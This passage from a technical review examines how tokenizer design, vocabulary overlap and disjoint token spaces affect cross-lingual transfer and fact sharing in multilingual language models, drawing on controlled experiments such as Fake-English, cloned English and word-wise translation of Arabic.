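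They first confirmed the gap in 1,989 small models covering 252 languages, which had trained on matching numbers of tokens. They then checked whether tokenizers cut agglutinative words in worse places. Across 22 languages, tokenizers cut at a chosen boundary between meaningful parts in 66% of agglutinative words and 53% of fusional ones, so they did better on agglutinative words. Matching these boundaries more often also didn't predict better model performance.

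Agglutinative text took only 3.5% more tokens, and the number of tokens a language needed didn't correlate with its model's performance. How evenly a tokenizer used its vocabulary explained a little of the performance gap. Every language had its own tokenizer, so no text was fragmented as severely as it can be with an English-heavy vocabulary, and the result doesn't rule out harm when a language needs five or ten times as many tokens.

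The remaining possible explanation was the amount of content in the training data. A language's byte premium is the number of bytes a text needs in that language divided by the number its English translation needs, and it can be as high as five. A gigabyte of text therefore holds much less content in some languages than in others. Arnett and Bergen used the Goldfish models, whose developers had scaled each language's training text by its byte premium. Across 154 languages, the difference between the two types was no longer statistically significant.

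Arnett and Bergen conclude that data rather than word structure explains most of the gap. The evidence favours this view but doesn't settle it. Average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was still 8% higher in agglutinative languages (143.6 against 132.6). The reported test statistic doesn't match its reported p-value, although neither would indicate a significant difference. The Goldfish models also differ from the earlier ones in ways other than their data. The study separates the effect of data quantity from that of word structure in models that have no second language to share features with. Multilingual models can have a similar shortage of content, as Harrasse and colleagues' models did for Arabic.

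### Changing only the tokenizer

The largest controlled comparison so far is *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026), which covers models trained with 54 different tokenizers on the same mixture of 31 languages. The main models all had 1.27 billion parameters, the same architecture and the same number of training tokens. In every language, changing the tokenizer altered performance more than changing the random seed did.

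Differences between languages accounted for 99.4% of the variation in performance, measured in bits per byte. Scripts differ in bytes per letter, so bits per byte differs widely between languages even if a model predicts them equally well. The 99.4% figure therefore doesn't mean that tokenizers account for less than 1% of the inequality between languages. The useful comparison is between tokenizers within one language.

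The choice of tokenizer mattered more for languages with less training text, with a rank correlation of −0.52 between a language's share of the data and the spread of its scores across tokenizers. Languages with little text also tend to have different scripts, and Meister and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. Omitting a language from the tokenizer's training text worsened its score in all 31 cases, most of all for Chinese and Korean. Extending the tokenizer's coverage from six languages to all 31 improved scores for 30 of them and had no measurable effect on English.

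Giving a language a larger share of the tokenizer's training text, however, could make the model worse at that language. Meister and colleagues reversed the usual proportions, so that the languages with the least model training data received the largest shares. Tamil received the largest share and worsened the most, by 0.267 bits per byte. When no training text was repeated, it still worsened by about half as much. In a separate test, equal shares also hurt the languages with the least text.

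Meister and colleagues suspect that the models had too little Tamil text to learn embeddings for the added tokens. Giving a language a larger share of the vocabulary normally makes its tokens longer, but each longer token appears less often in the training text. Reducing fragmentation can therefore make a language harder to learn when the model has little training text in that language.

The benefit may also appear too late for these tests to detect. Meister and colleagues mention *One Tokenizer to Rule Them All* (Abagyan and colleagues, 2025), which is about plasticity, or how easily a trained model learns new languages. A vocabulary that covers many languages in advance could make that easier even if it does little for the languages in the original training data.

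Within a language, higher fertility was associated with worse scores, but much of the apparent harm of fragmentation to prediction may come from training on less text. Every model in the main comparison trained on the same number of tokens, so a tokenizer that split text more finely gave its model less text to learn from. Meister and colleagues adjusted for this in four ways, and the link between shorter token sequences and better scores remained statistically significant in only one.

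Meister and colleagues didn't measure shared features, which could behave differently. In von Rad and colleagues' models, better overall quality explained only a small part of the tokenizer's effect on alignment. A tokenizer may therefore influence how closely a model aligns two languages even where it has little effect on how well the model predicts either one.

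## Whether shared tokens are needed for shared representations

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether shared tokens are necessary for a model to form shared representations of two languages, or merely helpful. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on Hindi and Urdu, intent recognition transferred well between the two languages only in text written in the International Phonetic Alphabet, the one form in which they share many tokens.

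### The anchor hypothesis

An anchor token is a token that two languages share and that may pull their representations together during training. Names, digits, loanwords and cognates (words with a common origin, such as "winter" in Dutch and English) can be anchors. *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (2019) gives the example of "DNA", which has a similar meaning even in languages as different as English and Chinese.

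Suppose a model learns to complete "Paris is the capital of" and "Paris est la capitale de la". Both sentences start from the same embedding for "Paris" and continue with the same token, "France". If the model gives "capital" and "capitale" similar vectors, it can reuse in French what it learned in English, so training moves their vectors closer together. The two words can then help align the words around them, and the effect may spread to words that share no tokens.

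In *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, Lample and Conneau (2019) introduced XLM, a model with one byte-pair vocabulary for all its languages. They wrote that shared subwords greatly improve the alignment of languages that share an alphabet, digits or proper nouns, but they took this claim from earlier work and did not test it.

*How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) proposed the anchor hypothesis for mBERT, but also reported evidence against a simple version of it. The study trained mBERT to recognise names in one language and tested it in another, for every pair of 16 languages. Scores were about the same over a wide range of overlap, and between 40% and 70% even for pairs that shared almost no word pieces. An English-only BERT scored near zero when the training and test languages used different scripts. The amount of overlap therefore had little effect on mBERT's scores,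 but its 104 languages still shared digits and punctuation, so some anchors remained.

Comparisons between existing languages could not settle the question. *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023) reviews studies of overlap and transfer, about half of which found a correlation between the two. Languages with many words in common also tend to have similar grammar and word order, so even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret.

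### Encoders trained without overlap

Three research groups then deliberately removed the overlap. All three used BERT-style encoders, which learn by predicting hidden tokens from the text on both sides. K and colleagues created Fake-English by adding a large constant to the Unicode number of every character in English text. Fake-English has the grammar, word frequencies and content of English but shares no characters with any other language. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, 2019) put a language label on every vocabulary entry. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (*On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, 2019) gave each language its own vocabulary.

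The table shows accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, after training on the task only in English or Fake-English. Guessing would score 33%.

| Study | Tested on | With overlap (%) | Without overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K and colleagues | Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 |
| | Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| | Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | French | 74.0 | 72.1 |
| | Russian | 68.1 | 67.5 |
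| | Chinese | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| Artetxe and colleagues | Average of 15 languages | 70.4 | 71.1 |

In K and colleagues' models, removing the shared tokens lowered scores by at most two points. Word order had a far larger effect. Randomly swapping word pieces within sentences during pretraining reduced accuracy in Hindi from 59.6% to as low as 43.1%.

Wu and colleagues concluded that languages align mainly because they pass through the same layers. When they gave each language its own embeddings, output layer and first six of eight layers, transfer to Russian and Chinese fell almost to chance. They also created more shared tokens by replacing some words in the training text with dictionary translations, which raised accuracy in Chinese to 72.1%. Shared tokens therefore helped, especially with a distant language, although the models could transfer between languages without them.

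Another possible reason separate vocabularies did slightly better in Artetxe and colleagues' experiment is that they gave each language more tokens. The shared vocabulary had 32,000 tokens for two languages, while the separate ones had 32,000 for each, so removing the overlap also reduced fragmentation. In their 15-language models, enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 70.5%. The extra tokens in the separate vocabularies could therefore have hidden a loss from having no tokens in common.

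Artetxe and colleagues also trained a model only on English, froze its layers, and learned new embeddings for a second language. The model averaged 67.8%, and 70.0% after they gave the new language its own position vectors and added noise during fine-tuning. Layers trained only on English could evidently process other languages when given suitable embeddings.

### What the encoders still had in common

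Two languages still share some things in an encoder when all overlap between their words is removed. BERT normally uses the same position vectors for every language, and the same special tokens to mark hidden words and the boundaries of a text. During training, it also replaces some words with random vocabulary entries, which puts words from one language into sentences of the other.

Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, removed these links one at a time. They trained very small models on a simplified English New Testament and a copy in "Fake-English", which they made by adding 2,048 to each token's ID. Their score averages how well a model matches words and sentences with their counterparts in the other language, using vectors from layers 0 and 8.

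| Change to the model or text | Score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Separate special tokens | 0.66 |
| No random replacement words | 0.68 |
| Separate position vectors | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.12 |
| All three, in a much larger model | 0.00 |
| Reversed word order in Fake-English | 0.01 |

The models predicted hidden words about equally well after most of these changes, so poor training doesn't explain the low scores. Shared positions are an especially strong link here because the two versions of each verse have the same words in the same places. But the result also held for natural languages. With all three changes, XNLI accuracy fell from 57% to 37% in German and from 45% to 38% in Hindi. The earlier encoders therefore still had other anchors after losing their shared words.

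### Related languages with little text

Patil, Talukdar and Sarawagi (2022), in *Overlap-based Vocabulary Generation Improves Cross-lingual Transfer Among Related Languages*, argued that the earlier experiments had left out the languages that need anchors most. They trained encoders on Hindi and Marathi, which are closely related and both use Devanagari, and shifted the Unicode numbers of Hindi text to remove the overlap. The table shows how many points Marathi lost:

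| Task | 110,000 Marathi documents | 20,000 Marathi documents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising names | 12.2 | 41.6 |
| Classifying texts | 2.7 | 41.3 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 6.6 | 7.8 |

With the smaller amount of text, the score for names fell from 58% to 17%. Accuracy in Hindi, the language in which the models had learned the task, stayed the same. Scores fell least for part-of-speech labelling, probably because it depends heavily on sentence structure, which Hindi and Marathi share. The effect also depended on the amount of data for English and Spanish. Removing the overlap lowered the score for names by 11.7 points when the model had only 20,000 Spanish documents, but hardly changed it when the model had a gigabyte of Spanish.

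A model with plenty of Marathi text can learn from context what a Marathi word means and how it relates to Hindi words. With little Marathi text, it relies more on words whose embeddings were already trained on Hindi text.

### Varying which tokens are shared

The models in these disputes were encoders, whereas current chatbots use decoders, which predict each token from the ones before it. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of overlap in decoders. It paired English with six other languages and trained a separate model for each pair under each of four overlap settings, for a total of 24 models. Each model had 12 layers and 85 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and was trained on about 6.6 billion tokens.

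All the models used the tokenizer of XLM-R, whose $N$ tokens (about 250,000) have numbers from 0 to $N-1$. Let $O$ be the set of tokens that occur in both languages' text, and $O'$ the part of it that a given model is allowed to share. The experimenters changed each token number $x$ to

$$x' = \begin{cases} x + N & \text{if the text is in the second language and } x \notin O', \\ x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

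For example, if "actor" has the number 5,000, its number in Spanish text becomes about 255,000 and it gets a separate embedding there, unless it belongs to $O'$. Every sentence is still split into tokens at the same places, so the experiment varies token identity while holding fragmentation fixed.

With full overlap, $O'$ is all of $O$, and with no overlap it is empty. The other two settings select tokens by how similar their meanings are in the two languages. To estimate this, Kallini and colleagues averaged each token's vectors from layer 5 of XLM-R over 100 occurrences in each language, then measured how similar the two averages were. One setting shared only the more similar half of the tokens, and the other shared only the less similar half. The less similar half includes false friends such as "pie", which means "foot" in Spanish.

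These are the XNLI accuracies in the second language after fine-tuning in English:

| Second language | Full overlap | Similar meanings only | Dissimilar meanings only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
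| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without overlap, the models scored close to chance (33%) in every language except Spanish and, to a lesser extent, Turkish. English accuracy stayed between 74% and 80% in all settings, so the models had learned the task but couldn't apply it in the second language. When the models had to find answers in a text, the Arabic F1 score fell from 29.6 with full overlap to 6.1 with none.

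Sharing mismatched tokens was much better than sharing nothing, but for distant languages it was worse than sharing tokens with similar meanings. Frequency doesn't easily explain the advantage of similar meanings. In the English–Arabic pair, tokens with similar meanings made up only 20% of the English text and 10% of the Arabic text, while mismatched tokens made up 68% and 8%. Sharing only the tokens with similar meanings gave almost the same Arabic accuracy as full overlap. Many of these tokens were English words that appear in Arabic text.

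The smaller differences in the table are weaker evidence, because each setting had only one training run. For instance, Turkish did better with similar tokens alone than with full overlap, while Chinese did worse.

### How mismatched tokens align the wrong words

Kallini and colleagues also looked inside the models, at layer 6. For each pair of languages, they took the 500 shared strings with the most similar meanings and the 500 with the least similar meanings, and compared each string's average vector in English with its average vector in the other language. They report the difference between the two groups in standard deviations:

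| Overlap setting | How much closer the strings with similar meanings are |
|---|---|
| Full, or similar meanings only | 1.3 to 5.1 |
| None | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Dissimilar meanings only: Spanish, German | About 0 |
| Dissimilar meanings only: the four other languages | −1.6 to −1.0 |

The negative values mean that the models placed strings with different meanings closer together than strings with the same meaning. When two meanings share one embedding, the layers have to use context to separate them. This separation is apparently easier when the languages are closely related, because the surrounding words help the model more.

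Part of this effect is automatic, since giving a string one embedding in both languages makes its vectors more similar at any layer. The full-overlap setting avoids this problem because it shares both groups of strings, and the models still separated the groups by meaning. But the analysis covers only words spelled alike, so it doesn't test the more important part of the hypothesis, which is whether anchors also brought together translations with different spellings, such as "dog" and "perro". The transfer results suggest that they did, because most words in an Arabic test sentence have no English lookalike.

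The models with no shared tokens aligned meanings slightly across languages, but their scores on the inference transfer test were mostly near chance, so a transfer test can evidently fail to detect a weak shared representation.

### Grammar and word prediction

Two studies from 2026 used similar vocabulary controls to test other abilities. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi et al., 2026) tests whether a grammatical rule carries over to a new language. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees with "dogs", although "donkey" is nearer. A model trained only on simple sentences has no evidence for whether verbs agree with their subject or with the nearest noun.

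The experimenters first trained models of GPT-2's smallest size on one language, either with or without sentences that reveal the correct rule. They then froze the layers and trained new embeddings on English text from which they had removed such sentences. The table shows how many percentage points the revealing sentences added to accuracy on an English agreement test:

| First language | Full overlap | 1,000 shared tokens | No overlap |
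|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| German | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Japanese | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

In the English-to-English case, the two languages have the same grammar, but the model gained almost nothing from having learned the rule when every word had a new token ID. Sharing a thousand tokens restored the full benefit, though only late in training. The effects are small, since even the best of these models scored only about 61%, where chance is 50%. On a second test, made from naturally occurring sentences, only English as a first language gave a reliable gain, and again only when the two languages shared tokens.

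Frozen layers can't be the whole reason for the failure, because Artetxe and colleagues also froze theirs and got good transfer to languages with separate vocabularies. But Yamaguchi and colleagues used much less text, 50 million tokens per language, repeated eight times.

Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, examined single words in models trained on 300 million tokens of Dutch and 100 million of English. They varied whether cognates such as "winter", and false friends such as "brand" (Dutch for "fire"), had one embedding or two. They then measured surprisal,

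$$s(w) = -\log_2 p(w \mid \text{context}),$$

which is low when the model finds a word easy to predict. With one embedding, both cognates and false friends were easier to predict than comparable words that exist in only one language. With two, the advantage disappeared. Dutch readers of English also read cognates faster, but the corresponding study of false friends found no advantage.

The main cause seems to be frequency. A shared embedding receives training from both languages, whatever the word means in each. For false friends in Dutch sentences, a word's frequency in English helped predict its surprisal even after adjustment for its frequency in Dutch. Sharing a token can therefore help a model by giving its embedding more training as well as by linking meanings across languages, and only the linking of meanings is evidence of a shared concept.

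The models of Škrjanec and colleagues shared names and punctuation in every condition, yet the sentence contexts of the two languages remained dissimilar. This is some evidence against the idea that a few shared anchor tokens quickly align everything else. But the models were trained for only two epochs, and the study compared the contexts of the same word form, not translations.

### Why the results differ

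K and colleagues' encoder scored 59.6% on Hindi inference with no overlap, while Kallini and colleagues' decoders scored close to chance in most languages. Both groups used 12 layers of about the same width, so model size can't explain the gap, but model type might. Dufter and Schütze found that shared special tokens and random replacement words help. Encoders have both, while decoders normally lack the replacement words. The effect of model type remains uncertain because no one has trained both types on the same text with the same overlap settings.

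Decoders can at least align languages whose words have little overlap. Von Rad and colleagues found substantial alignment between English and Arabic, and Karne found similar features for Serbian sentences in two scripts. Both pairs presumably still shared digits, punctuation and some names, and Karne's models had also learned many other languages that could serve as bridges. A model may need some shared tokens as anchors, but not many. The 1,000 tokens in the grammar experiment fit this explanation. So does the finding in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) that sharing the most frequent 2% of tokens between two copies of English restored much of the transfer. Pairs of natural languages almost always have that much in common.

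Training length could also contribute. In Dufter and Schütze's small models, the two languages aligned late, when predictions had almost stopped improving. In their larger model, most of the alignment appeared only after the model had begun to overfit its small training text. K and colleagues trained for two million steps on roughly a gigabyte of text per language, so their models must have seen the same text many times. Kallini and colleagues used a far larger collection and may have stopped training before the models without overlap had aligned. In von Rad and colleagues' models, alignment was generally still rising as training approached 30 billion tokens, especially for languages in different scripts.

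The effect of model size probably depends on the amount of training data. Dufter and Schütze's larger model aligned Fake-English with English less well, whereas Karne's larger models treated the two Serbian scripts more alike. A large model trained on only 228,000 words of English has enough capacity to store two languages separately, while one trained on trillions of tokens benefits more from reusing what it has learned.

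### When fragmentation creates the overlap

Splitting words more finely increases vocabulary overlap between languages, but the shared tokens carry less meaning. If a tokenizer keeps the Dutch "winter" and the English "winter" whole, the languages share one token with one meaning. If it splits text into letters, they share six tokens, but "winter" also shares "i", "n" and "r" with "prison". At the extreme, a tokenizer that splits text into bytes uses the same vocabulary for every language.

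A high overlap count can be a sign of fragmentation. Kallini and colleagues note that splitting languages with little text too finely inflates the overlap between them. Raw counts can mislead even without fine splitting. By their count, English and Arabic share 70% of the distinct tokens found in either, largely because each language's collection contains some text in the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude tokens made only of punctuation or spaces from their frequency-based measure. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025) breaks overlap down by token length, which helps distinguish shared words from shared fragments.

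Fragmentation can also hide useful overlap. Patil and colleagues give a toy example in which English text contains "University" ten times and "versity" six times, while German, Dutch and Frisian together contain four words beginning with "Universit". Ordinary byte-pair encoding adds "versity" to the vocabulary because it is the most frequent candidate, with 16 occurrences against 14 for "Universit". This gives English a longer token that the other languages can't use.

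Their alternative, Overlap BPE, also rewards sharing. If $f_j$ is a candidate's frequency in language $j$, its score in the version that worked best is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j f_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \text{low}} \max_{h \in \text{high}} \min(f_i, f_h),$$

where "low" and "high" are the languages with little and much text. "Universit" now scores 9 and "versity" 8, so the shared stem wins. In encoders trained on twelve languages, the method raised average accuracy in the nine with less text from 65.5% to 68.0% on text classification and from 52.1% to 54.0% on inference. It also gave these languages more tokens of their own. But when Patil and colleagues gave them more tokens through heavier sampling alone, only text classification improved.

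Two languages can also have tokens that correspond without being identical. *Beyond Literal Token Overlap* (2025) measures this by statistically identifying tokens that regularly appear in translations of each other. Its score predicted transfer better than a measure of literal overlap. A whole word such as "dog" has a regular counterpart in Spanish, but a fragment that occurs in hundreds of unrelated words does not. Fragmentation could therefore weaken the correspondence between languages even if it increases the number of tokens they share.

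Experiments with Fake-English support this, because they can change how words are split without creating shared tokens. *Wine is Not v i n* (2021) split English and Fake-English into pieces of various sizes and found that their representations matched best when the pieces were similar in size in both. The sizes differ when a fragmented language is paired with English text whose words are mostly left whole.

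K and colleagues' comparison of characters with word pieces also used languages with no tokens in common. Using characters lowered XNLI accuracy by 8.3 points in Spanish, 7.9 in Hindi and 6.7 in Russian. But accuracy in Fake-English itself fell by more than six points, so only 0.2 to 2.0 points of each loss came from a wider gap between Fake-English and the other language. In these models, fine splitting mostly made the task harder in every language and harmed transfer comparatively little.

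## Disjoint tokens and the failure to share facts

Most transfer tests measure a skill, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Transfer of facts is harder to test, because nobody knows how often a given fact appeared in a model's training text in each language. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues solved this problem by inventing the facts. They trained models from scratch on two languages, added each fact to the training text a known number of times, and tested whether a model could recall a fact in one language after being trained on it in the other.

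### What an exposure in another language is worth

Each of the 2,048 facts gives a made-up name one attribute, as in "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks." A language model wrote 200 to 300 short texts about each fact in each language, along with five multiple-choice questions that were excluded from the training data. The names are written in each language's own script, so the English and Arabic forms of "Arqous" share no tokens.

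Gaber and colleagues divided the facts into 16 groups of 128. Each group had a different combination of exposures, with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in language A and the same four options in language B. They then fitted a straight line to the accuracy on questions in language A,

$$\text{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B,$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of exposures. The cross-lingual equivalence score is the ratio of the two slopes:

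$$\text{score}_{B \to A} = 100 \times \frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}.$$

A score of 100% means reading a fact in language B helps as much as reading it in language A, and 0% means it doesn't help at all.

For example, in a model with 360 million parameters trained on equal numbers of English and Arabic tokens, accuracy on English questions rose by 49.0 percentage points per thousand English exposures and by 0.312 points per thousand Arabic exposures. The score is the ratio of the second slope to the first, 0.64%. Averaging this with the score for Arabic questions gives 0.9%. The English–Russian score was 1.9%. An English–Arabic model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 20 times as many tokens, reached 5.9%.

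The scores are noisy. The 95% interval for the 0.9% score runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, so a small negative score can't be distinguished from zero. Comparisons between two models are more precise, because both are tested on the same facts. But each setting had only one training run, and the intervals don't include variation between runs.

The languages did help each other in some way. Adding Arabic text lowered the small model's perplexity on English from 20.5 to 19.5. But hardly any of the facts in the Arabic text carried over to English.

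### Two copies of English

Arabic differs from English in many ways, so the low score could have several causes. Gaber and colleagues removed nearly all of these differences by training on two copies of English that shared no token IDs, as earlier researchers had done with encoders. The tokenizer splits every word at the same places in both copies, so they are equally fragmented.

The score was −2.6% at 360 million parameters and −1.5% at 7 billion. When the smaller model trained on the same documents in both copies, the score was −0.1%. Disjoint token spaces are therefore enough to stop facts from transferring between the copies, at least when each copy supplies half the text.

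The experimenters then restored part of the connection by tying embeddings, or forcing some of the numbers in a token's embedding to equal those of its counterpart. The score was 8.6% with 20% of the numbers tied and 82.7% with 50% tied. Sharing only the most frequent 0.5% of the vocabulary, about 330 whole tokens, also worked well, giving a score of 43.1%. How much text the shared tokens cover matters more than how many there are. Of two sets that each contained 8% of the vocabulary, the one covering 69% of the text scored 66.9%, and the one covering 47% scored 51.7%.

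When matching tokens only started with identical embeddings, which training could then change, the score was 78.6%. Gaber and colleagues conclude that training actively drives matching tokens apart. That conclusion seems too strong, since the matching embeddings still had an average similarity of 0.94 after training, where 1 means identical.

In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) ran a similar test on models with up to about a billion parameters, but measured how well the models predicted text. Dividing the text among more copies slowed learning. A model with 42 million parameters and eight copies took five times as many steps to reach a given loss as the same model with one copy. Starting the copies with identical embeddings eliminated the slowdown. The network can therefore use the same weights for every copy, but training from a random start doesn't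 lead it to do so.

Translations in the training data often failed to help. Howe and Wingate included passages that appeared in one copy and then in another. The models learned to translate them almost perfectly, but with two copies, their predictions on ordinary text didn't improve. With eight copies, a billion-parameter model recovered roughly half of the loss, but only when translations made up at least half of its training data.

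Two copies can also be connected without shared tokens. When Gaber and colleagues mixed words from both copies within 60% of the documents, the score rose to 71.8%, though the copies still had no tokens in common. The same technique never scored above 2.2% for English and Arabic. An extra training objective that pulled together the activations of matching Arabic and English passages reached only 2.5%.

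How the training text is divided between the copies also matters. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained models on cloned English in different proportions. With a 50/50 split, a model predicted each copy slightly worse than a model trained on that copy alone. With a 90/10 split, it predicted the rarer copy as well as a model trained only on that copy with about twice as much of its text. The similarity between the embeddings of matching tokens also rose from 0.02 to 0.28.

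Most large models are trained on far more English than any other language, so the 90/10 split is closer to normal practice. Gaber and colleagues didn't test that split, so their result for equal copies may exaggerate the barrier. But Schäfer and colleagues measured text prediction and language tasks, not recall of new facts, and they found a much smaller benefit for real languages. With separate vocabularies and 10% French, the gain in French was equivalent to only 5% more text, and the model's vectors for English and French translations did not become more similar.

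### Similar structure and shared knowledge

Facts learned in one copy of English didn't carry over to the other, but the model arranged the two copies' embeddings in much the same way, in different orientations. The embeddings of matching tokens were unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.01. When Gaber and colleagues fitted a linear map from one copy's embeddings to the other's using 80% of the tokens, the similarity for the remaining tokens rose to 0.56.

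Such similarity can arise even when the languages are learned by separate models. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on only one language, and found that a rotation could approximately map one model's internal vectors onto another's. Inserting a rotated vector from an English model into a German one changed the German model's factual prediction in 85% of cases. Similar structure can evidently come from what languages have in common and from the world they describe.

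But the researchers calculated the rotation themselves, from pairs of matching examples. A model that has learned two similar structures separately may have no way to convert one into the other. In that case, training it on the statement that Arqous is a spice in the first copy of English would not teach it that fact in the second copy.

This distinction helps reconcile results that seem to conflict. Large models activate many of the same features for a Serbian sentence in either script, which shows that they represent its meaning similarly, but not that they could recall in Cyrillic a fact they had read only in Latin script. Von Rad and colleagues found that a better tokenizer increased the overlap between the neurons that support a fact in English and those that support it in Arabic. But they tested only facts that the model already answered correctly in both languages, and it could have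 learned those facts separately in each language.

*mOthello* (2024) also found that aligned representations do not guarantee transfer between languages. It trained models on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, written in several invented languages. Shared anchor tokens could align the models' representations without enabling transfer, but training the models to predict a common set of outputs across the languages produced both.

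### Writing Arabic in English tokens

Gaber and colleagues next tried to remove the barrier between real languages. Their method, word-wise translation, replaces each Arabic word with an English equivalent before tokenization and keeps the original word order. An Arabic sentence meaning "The disjoint languages failed to share knowledge" becomes "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge".

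The replacement has to be reversible, so that users can read and write ordinary Arabic. If two Arabic words both translate as "dog", one becomes "dog1". The dictionary covers 99.7% of the words in running text, and the rest are spelled out in Latin letters.

The score rose from 0.9% to 12.6% at 360 million parameters and from 5.9% to 12.5% at 7 billion. The Russian score rose from 1.9% to 23.3% at the smaller size. English perplexity also improved slightly in each case. Fact transfer was higher from Arabic to English (17.9%) than from English to Arabic (7.3%), perhaps because many English tokens never appear in the translated Arabic.

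The sharing of facts improved even though fragmentation, measured by token count, got worse, so a lower token count can't explain the gain. The average Arabic document grew 30%, from 709 tokens to 921, partly because of the added numbers. Under a fixed token budget, the model therefore trained on about 23% fewer Arabic documents.

Fragmentation may still be harmful. Many of the new tokens are whole English words such as "the" and "languages", which carry more meaning than typical fragments of an Arabic word. To test whether this alone explains the gain, the experimenters shuffled the dictionary, so that each Arabic word was always replaced by the same unrelated English word. The text still consisted mostly of English words, but the score fell to 3.0%. Spelling all the Arabic in Latin letters gave a score of −0.3%. Neither score differs clearly from the one for ordinary Arabic, so the shared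 tokens evidently need matching meanings.

The shuffled dictionary also helps to assess a competing explanation, that models fail to share facts because they can tell which language a text is in. In a controlled study, *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) found that models store facts separately for each language when the language of a text is informative and easy to detect, and that the separation begins very early in training. Disjoint tokens reveal the language at every position. Word-wise translation removes this clue, but so does a shuffled dictionary, and with the shuffled dictionary facts still didn't transfer between languages.

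The dictionary adds information as well as shared tokens. Gaber and colleagues built it with Qwen2.5-32B, a model that could already handle both languages, so the small model no longer had to learn which words correspond. Mixing Arabic and English words within documents, using a version of the same dictionary, had almost no effect. A dictionary therefore seems to help much more when it determines the tokens.

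### Why most of the gap remains

Even after word-by-word translation, an Arabic exposure loses most of its value. The table compares the effect of similar changes on two copies of English and on English and Arabic, all in models with 360 million parameters. In the two rows with tied embeddings, the Arabic is already translated word by word.

| What the two languages share | Two copies of English | English and Arabic |
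|---|---|---|
| No tokens matched by the experimenters | −2.6% | 0.9% |
| 8% of tokens, with matching meanings | 51.7% | 1.6% |
| 50% of each matching embedding | 82.7% | 1.7% |
| 90% of each matching embedding | 95.8% | 9.6% |
| The full token space, with matching meanings | 100% | 12.6% |
| The full token space, with mismatched meanings | −2.6% | 3.0% |

Gaber and colleagues find that separate tokens account for the entire failure to share facts in the copies of English, but unifying the token space for Arabic recovers only about an eighth of full sharing. The remaining gap could come from Arabic grammar, from words with no exact English equivalent, or from a dictionary that ignores context.

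The size of the improvement also depends on the straight line used to calculate the score. Accuracy rises steeply over the first few hundred exposures and levels off at around a thousand. A curve of the form

$$\text{acc}_A = a \log(N_A + \gamma N_B + 1) + b$$

fits the data better, and $\gamma$ is the number of native exposures that one exposure in the other language is worth. By this measure, word-wise translation at 360 million parameters raises the score from 0.15% to only 0.49%. A thousand exposures in one language would then be worth about five in the other.

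The two estimates differ partly because the first five native exposures raise accuracy much more than five later ones. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because changes in one of the curve's three fitted numbers can partly offset changes in the others. Word-wise translation helps by either method, but the 12.6% is better understood as a comparison of accuracy gains over this range of exposures than as a fixed conversion rate between Arabic and English.

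The Arabic training text was machine-translated from English web pages, so it may follow English sentence patterns more closely than ordinary Arabic does. This could make facts easier to share, but the model shared almost none until its tokens changed. Word-wise translation helped even more with Russian, whose training text was written by Russian speakers, so the gain doesn't depend on machine-translated text.

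Model size is a more serious uncertainty. From 360 million to 7 billion parameters, the score for ordinary Arabic rose by five points while the score after word-wise translation stayed the same, so the advantage of unified tokens shrank from 11.7 points to 6.6. It might shrink further in larger models, although the two copies of English showed no improvement with size.

### Facts across scripts in large models

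Current models still have trouble recalling facts across scripts. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tests five large open models that reason before answering. Each question exists in several languages. The questions are about local facts, such as details about a Serbian monastery, that probably appear in only one or a few languages.

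They estimated how the chance of a correct answer depends on how the language of the question relates to the source language, in which the fact originates. They adjusted for the model, the source language and the model's reading comprehension in the language of the question. A shared script was associated with an accuracy gain of 12.1 percentage points on one dataset and 13.3 on the other. Once they accounted for script, it made no significant difference whether the languages belonged to the same family or even were the same language.

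One would expect this pattern if disjoint tokens block the sharing of facts, but it can't confirm that explanation. Bandarkar and colleagues didn't measure vocabulary overlap or fragmentation, and a change of script usually affects both. Translating a question into another script can also make a rare name ambiguous, which would make the question harder regardless of the tokenizer.

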